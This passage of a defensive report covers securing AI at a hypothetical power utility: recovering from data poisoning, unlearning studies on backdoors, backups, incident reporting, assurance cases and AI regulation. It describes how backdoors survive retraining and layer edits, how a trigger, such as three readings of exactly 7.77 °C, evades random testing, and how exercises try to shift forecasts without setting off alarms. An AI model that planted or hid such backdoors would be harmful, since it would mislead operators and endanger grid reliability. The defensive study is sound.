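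If the copy from 1 October is clean, the forecaster trained on that date is probably safe to restore. It is five months old, so its winter forecasts are about 10 MW too low, and planners can add the difference by hand.

Restoring the old weights is not enough, because the next monthly retraining would use the altered records and make the forecasts too low again. The operator therefore stops all retraining until it has cleaned the data.

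Developers often save time by retraining from the existing weights, but if those weights have been tampered with, clean data isn't enough to restore the model. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly. The operator therefore retrains from random weights or from the trusted version.

Staff clean the data by undoing every revision signed with the two accounts. This also removes legitimate corrections, such as estimates for a meter that was stuck at zero, which staff then have to redo. If they suspect that readings collected since 9 October were false from the start, they can drop them all. They would lose about 3,600 of the 26,280 records, or 14%, including most of a winter, but this is safer than keeping an unknown number of false readings.

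### Removing poison without retraining

For some simple models, staff can remove a false record's effect exactly by subtracting its contributions. The poisoned toy model's weight is one sum divided by another, 15,000 / 525. The false record, 20 degrees below the threshold with an excess of 500 MW, added 20 × 500 = 10,000 to the first sum and 20² = 400 to the second. Subtracting these amounts gives a weight of 5,000 / 125 = 40, the correct value.

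*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to larger models that combine fixed features with steps with exact formulas. In 2,400 tests, deleting data this way gave the same model as full retraining, apart from rounding errors, but staff still have to know which records to delete.

An ordinary neural network has no such sums to subtract from. Researchers have proposed many shortcuts, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the trained weights. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these methods, giving them every poisoned example, which is more than a real defender could expect. None could undo all the kinds of poisoning tested on image and language models. *MUBox* (2025) also found that results varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting.

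Defenders usually find only some of the poisoned data, and even full retraining without that data can fail to repair the model. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1% of a set of training images and found that deleting 80% of the manipulated images before retraining did not remove the effect. One unlearning method removed a simple backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated images identified, but it reduced the model's overall accuracy and failed completely against images with swapped labels.

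Retraining a model without the poisoned data a defender has found can appear to succeed yet leave a backdoor working. In December 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in an image classifier and assumed that the defender had found 10% of the poisoned images. After retraining without those images, the triggers still worked 76% to 100% of the time. Editing a single layer of the network reduced this to between 1.5% and 7.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

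But the backdoor was still stored in earlier layers. After the researchers edited the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored the backdoor almost fully. The same step left a model that had never had the backdoor at 1% to 2%. They also proved that no test of a model's outputs can show that data is gone from it, because a model that still holds the information can produce outputs identical to those of one that doesn't.

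These experiments did not involve demand forecasts, but they give the operator little reason to try editing the backdoor out of a forecaster that it can retrain from scratch. An edited forecaster could pass every reference test, and the backdoor could still return at the next retraining if a few false records remained in the data. The operator can't retrain the assistant from scratch, so it would have to return to an earlier approved version, or switch to another developer's model if the backdoor was there from the start.

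### Backups an intruder can't alter

All of this depends on having old copies to go back to. If the same account can delete both the original data and its backup, both can be lost together, as the PocketOS founder thought had happened when his database was deleted. The operator's backup system has its own administrators and passwords. It fetches files from the AI servers, so those servers need no permission to write to it.

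One set of copies is on storage that prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a file until a fixed date. Another is on disks that staff disconnect and keep in a different building. Each set contains the training data, weights, software, settings and hashes, because the weights are useless without the program that runs them.

The copies have to go back to before the tampering began, even if the attacker worked slowly. In the October case, if the operator kept only the last three months of copies, all of them would contain false records by March. The operator keeps monthly copies for five years, which takes up 120 megabytes for the 2-megabyte forecaster's weights. Locked storage also prevents staff from deleting a poisoned copy, so they mark it as unsafe in a separate signed list.

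An untested backup may not work. If the data, weights, software and passwords each have a 95% chance of being complete and usable, there is only an 81% chance that all four are. Twice a year, an engineer who didn't build the forecaster restores it on an isolated machine, using only the backups and the written instructions. The restored model must reproduce its approved predictions exactly. The engineer records how long the restoration took and corrects any wrong instructions.

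### Who to tell, and how fast

The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states apply through their own laws, requires operators of essential services to report significant incidents to the national authority or its response team. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and state whether it suspects a malicious act. It must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. An incident can be significant if it could have caused severe disruption, so a poisoned forecast may qualify even if reserves covered every gap.

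In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires reports to CISA within 72 hours for substantial incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA expected to finish the rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

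Other US reporting duties already apply. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The hypothetical operator keeps a paper list of every authority it must report to, with phone numbers and deadlines.

Slow tampering makes it hard to say when the incident-reporting period began, because staff may spend weeks unsure whether they are seeing tampering or drift. The operator's lawyers and engineers therefore agreed beforehand that the period starts when an independent record contradicts the AI's data and nobody can explain the difference by the end of the shift. The supervisor writes down the time. The operator also warns the model's supplier and neighbouring utilities that use the same product, since the attacker may have reached them too.

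## Judging whether the protection is adequate

The invented operator now has dozens of protections, from hashed meter readings to sealed envelopes in a safe. An auditor, insurer or regulator may want to know whether these are enough. They can't judge that from a list of measures, because an operator can have every measure on the list and still leave one account that can undo them all.

### Claims, evidence and conditions

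An assessor should ask for a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which it holds. Safety engineers call a structured set of these an assurance case. The operator makes three claims narrower than "the forecaster is secure", which is too vague to test.

| | Claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Today's model is the one two people approved, and nobody has changed its training records unnoticed | Hash checks at every start, signed revisions, comparison with the generation records | The meters were right to begin with, and no intruder controls both sets of records |
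| Availability | Planners can complete tomorrow's schedule by noon, with or without the model | Log of late forecasts, times and errors from the manual drills | Somebody can find out tomorrow's temperature, and two trained planners are on shift |
| Access | No single account can alter old demand records or install new weights | Permission lists, approval logs, a tester's failed attempts from each type of account | Approvers read what they approve, and no intruder controls two of their accounts |

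The assessor should spend most of their time on the last column. The attackers at Binance controlled two developers' systems, the situation that the access claim excludes. The operator should be able to name someone who checks each condition and say what happens when one fails.

Evidence also gets out of date. A permission list from January is weak evidence of who has access in July, and an accuracy test applies only to the model version tested. Since the operator retrains the forecaster every month, each piece of evidence needs a date and a model hash.

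An assessor can also check which claims the operator leaves out. The operator doesn't claim that the forecaster has no backdoor, because none of its tests could support that. This omission is a reason to trust its other claims slightly more.

### What exercises, audits and drills show

In an attack exercise, hired testers try to reach a goal, such as lowering tomorrow's forecast by 200 MW without setting off an alarm. They work on a copy of the system to avoid disrupting the plant. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers couldn't reach the goal in the time they had.

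Testers usually have little time. Two testers working for ten days put in 20 person-days. The attacker at level 3 of RAND's scale has ten experts for several months, which is about 600 person-days if "several" means three months of 20 working days each. The operator can partly make up for this difference by giving the testers a head start, such as a planner's password and a full description of the model.

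An audit checks whether staff follow the rules. If 5% of the year's changes to demand records lacked a second approval and an auditor checked 30 changes at random, the chance that all 30 had one would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A program that checks every log entry would find all the missing approvals, so sampling makes more sense for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the reason given for a change was plausible. Neither method can show that the approver read the change.

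A restoration drill shows that the backups work and how long recovery takes, but not whether they are clean, because a poisoned model restores as smoothly as a good one. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a summary of draft NIST guidance, lists two remedies: testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning or drift, and checking restored components again before returning to normal operation.

### What 300 successful tests prove

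Suppose the operator tests the forecaster on 300 days chosen independently and at random, and it never makes an unacceptable error. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

If about 300 tests produce no failures, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Two successful restoration drills a year for five years give only ten successes, which by the exact calculation are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at the same confidence level.

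The calculation is valid only if the days are independent and resemble the ones the forecaster will face. Three hundred consecutive days from two mild winters would meet neither condition.

It also doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. For example, the backdoor described in the section on training data responds to three successive readings of exactly 7.77 °C. If a tester picks sequences at random from the roughly 216 billion possible ones, the chance that 300 tests include the trigger is about one in 720 million. The forecaster passes, and its failure rate on random inputs really is far below 1%, but an attacker who knows the trigger succeeds every time.

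Testing with 300 attempted attacks instead of random inputs would give better evidence, but the calculation would still be invalid. The testers' attacks aren't a random sample of what a future attacker will try, and an attacker who sees what failed can change approach.

Stronger claims rest on limits that hold for every input. In the earlier example of a forecaster that uses 24 hourly temperatures, no attacker can move the forecast by more than 120 MW if every reading is within 1 °C of the true value. Researchers can compute similar bounds for some small neural networks, but the bounds are often too loose to be useful, and the computation soon becomes impractical for larger networks. A cap enforced outside the model, such as the 50 MW limit on automatic adjustments, provides a bound without any analysis of the model. An assessor then only has to check that the cap works and that an intruder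 can't change it.

### Voluntary standards

Assessors prefer to measure an operator against a published standard rather than the operator's own claims, but most standards specific to AI security are unfinished.

The main exception comes from the European standards body ETSI. Its baseline security requirements for AI, EN 304 223, grew out of a UK government code of practice and set 13 principles that run from design to disposal. They cover threat assessment, supply chains, testing, monitoring and documentation, and they assign duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. The invented operator has all three roles for its forecaster. For the assistant, the operator can use the requirements as a list of what to request from the developer, including hashes of the model's components.

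The ETSI document is a baseline for AI in every industry, so it can't specify how large a forecasting error an electricity company's tests must catch, or how long the company must be able to run without the model. An operator could meet the baseline and still have no workable manual method.

NIST has four relevant unfinished projects. NIST (2026) released a draft of its new taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. This edition concentrates on attacks on AI agents and adds a separate index of them. A taxonomy helps an assessor check that an exercise hasn't skipped a whole type of attack, but it doesn't set a level of protection to reach.

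*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a checklist. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and Inside Privacy reports that its examples of AI to secure include AI that balances loads on power grids. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and planned a fuller one for 2026, but doesn't appear to have released it yet. According to KPMG, the preliminary draft gives each suggestion one of three priority levels and leaves organisations to decide what to adopt, based on their own needs and tolerance for risk.

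The third project would be the most useful for an audit, because it covers individual controls. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five uses, including predictive models, language-model assistants and agents. (Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal documents now write "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.) So far the project lists only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models, the one that would fit the forecaster.

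Only the fourth project is specifically about infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation, old equipment and rigorous testing. Examples include a plant-monitoring system that detects when conditions move outside the range in which engineers verified it, and an optimisation system that degrades gracefully and alerts its supervisors. The concept note describes well what an assessor should look for, but it contains no requirements, and no draft of the profile seems to have followed.

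CISA and its partners noted in December 2025 that AI standards are written mainly for office computing, and that gap will remain until the profile exists. Standards for industrial control systems, such as the IEC 62443 series, cover networks, accounts and updates but were not written with poisoned training data in mind. For now, an assessor has to use both kinds of standard and settle conflicts between them case by case.

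### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a general law on AI that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, these include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must cope with errors and faults, for which the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this requires measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

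That covers most of the attacks in the earlier sections, but "appropriate" is vague. The Act doesn't set a maximum error, list the tests to run or specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one such standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

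Whether Article 15 applies depends on the meaning of "safety component", which the EU has just changed. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. According to the regulation's introductory text, systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation do not meet the first test.

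For infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidelines cover only AI that directly protects its physical integrity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The firm says they exclude systems that only inform people, optimise something or provide cybersecurity.

The forecaster is therefore probably not high-risk, although a bad forecast could contribute to a blackout. The fault predictor's classification depends on how its provider describes it. It is an optimisation tool if its stated purpose is to save on maintenance, but it looks like a safety component if that purpose is to prevent transformer fires. The assistant, which the operator ranked as the most dangerous system, is also one of the hardest to classify. It helps users, which suggests that it is exempt, but the second test concerns the consequences of a component's failure, and a wrong step in a switching plan could kill someone.

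None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A high-risk system already in service when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Presumably retraining the same model on another month of data doesn't count as a significant design change, whereas letting it start power stations might. An operator that installs a system in November 2027 could in principle run it for many years without having to meet Article 15.

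### NIS2 and the North American grid standards

NIS2 already covers the operator's AI, because it applies to the networks and information systems that an essential service relies on, whatever software they run. The directive requires operators to report incidents and to take ten kinds of measures, including risk analysis, backups and crisis management, supply-chain security, access control, multifactor authentication where appropriate, and procedures for judging whether the measures work. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures. The maximum fine for essential services must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

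None of the ten measures mentions AI. An assessor can argue that risk analysis must cover poisoned training data if a model influences the power supply, but an operator that has never considered this could pass a superficial inspection.

The North American standards are more detailed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid, and they become mandatory in the United States once federal regulators approve them. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. For the more important systems, utilities must control electronic access, record the approved software configuration, verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier makes that possible, and test their recovery plans at least every 15 months.

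The standards apply mainly to equipment that could affect the grid within 15 minutes if it failed or somebody misused it. This test suits a relay or a control-room server. A model that adjusts voltages every few seconds would also meet it, but a day-ahead forecasting model normally would not, because its forecasts take much longer to do harm. Many of the rules can also apply to a computer simply because it is on the same protected network as critical equipment.

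Even where the standards apply, a utility could replace a model's weights without recording a change, because the required configuration record includes operating systems, applications and security patches but doesn't name model weights. The standards also have no test for poisoned data or drift.

The table shows how the three sets of rules would probably apply to the operator's systems. A lawyer might dispute several entries.

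| | AI Act, high-risk duties | NIS2 | CIP standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Probably exempt, as it informs planners | Covered | Probably exempt, as harm takes hours |
| Fault predictor | Depends on its stated purpose | Covered | Covered if its server is inside the protected network |
| Language-model assistant | Unclear | Covered | Mostly exempt, but rules on sensitive grid information may cover the documents it reads |

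### Should the rules be mandatory?

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, argues that voluntary guidance has not been enough. In October 2026 it asked CISA for a binding directive on operational technology (OT) in US federal agencies, covering inventories, network separation, remote access and tested backups. Greig reports that the coalition cited a government audit in which only 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully met requirements to list their connected devices, two years after the deadline. The coalition also wants each agency to name one responsible official, because often neither the IT department nor the people who run the buildings take responsibility for OT.

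The audit complicates the coalition's case, though, because the White House already required the inventories. The agencies had failed to meet an existing duty, which suggests that enforcement matters more than whether a document is called binding. The directive would also not apply to private or local utilities, although the coalition expects it to influence them. Some of the coalition's founding members sell OT security products and would gain from stricter rules.

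Opponents of mandatory rules have blocked at least one important requirement. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to assess cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water-industry associations joined them. They argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small utilities would struggle with the cost. A court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. Nobody can know whether inspections would have prevented the 2026 attacks on water systems, but an inspector can find a controller that is exposed to the internet with a default password.

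One of those associations, the American Water Works Association, has since supported mandatory standards that the water sector would help write, much as the power industry does through NERC, so its objection was partly to who writes the rules.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The EU's own reasons for the delay partly support her, since it concluded that missing standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But these problems justify finishing the standards before enforcing the Act, and don't show that its requirements are wrong.

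NIST's approach is the main working alternative. In its plans for the overlays, NIST says organisations can take "as many – or as few" of its AI guidance's suggestions as suit them. This allows for differences between a hospital and a dam, and NIST can revise its advice faster than a legislature can amend a law. It also lets a badly run utility take none. The guidance may not stay entirely voluntary, since KPMG expects that regulators could use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care.

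The better arguments for and against making security measures compulsory apply to different measures. Listing equipment, replacing default passwords, separating networks and testing backups have been good practice for years and will probably remain so. An inspector can check them, and a utility that neglects them endangers its neighbours as well as itself, which is a good reason to make them compulsory. Methods for detecting poisoned data or backdoors are much less settled. A law that required a particular backdoor test could oblige operators to keep paying for it long after attackers had learned to evade it. For these risks, it seems more sensible to require operators to state what protection they claim, on what evidence and under what conditions, and to leave the choice of method to guidance that can change.
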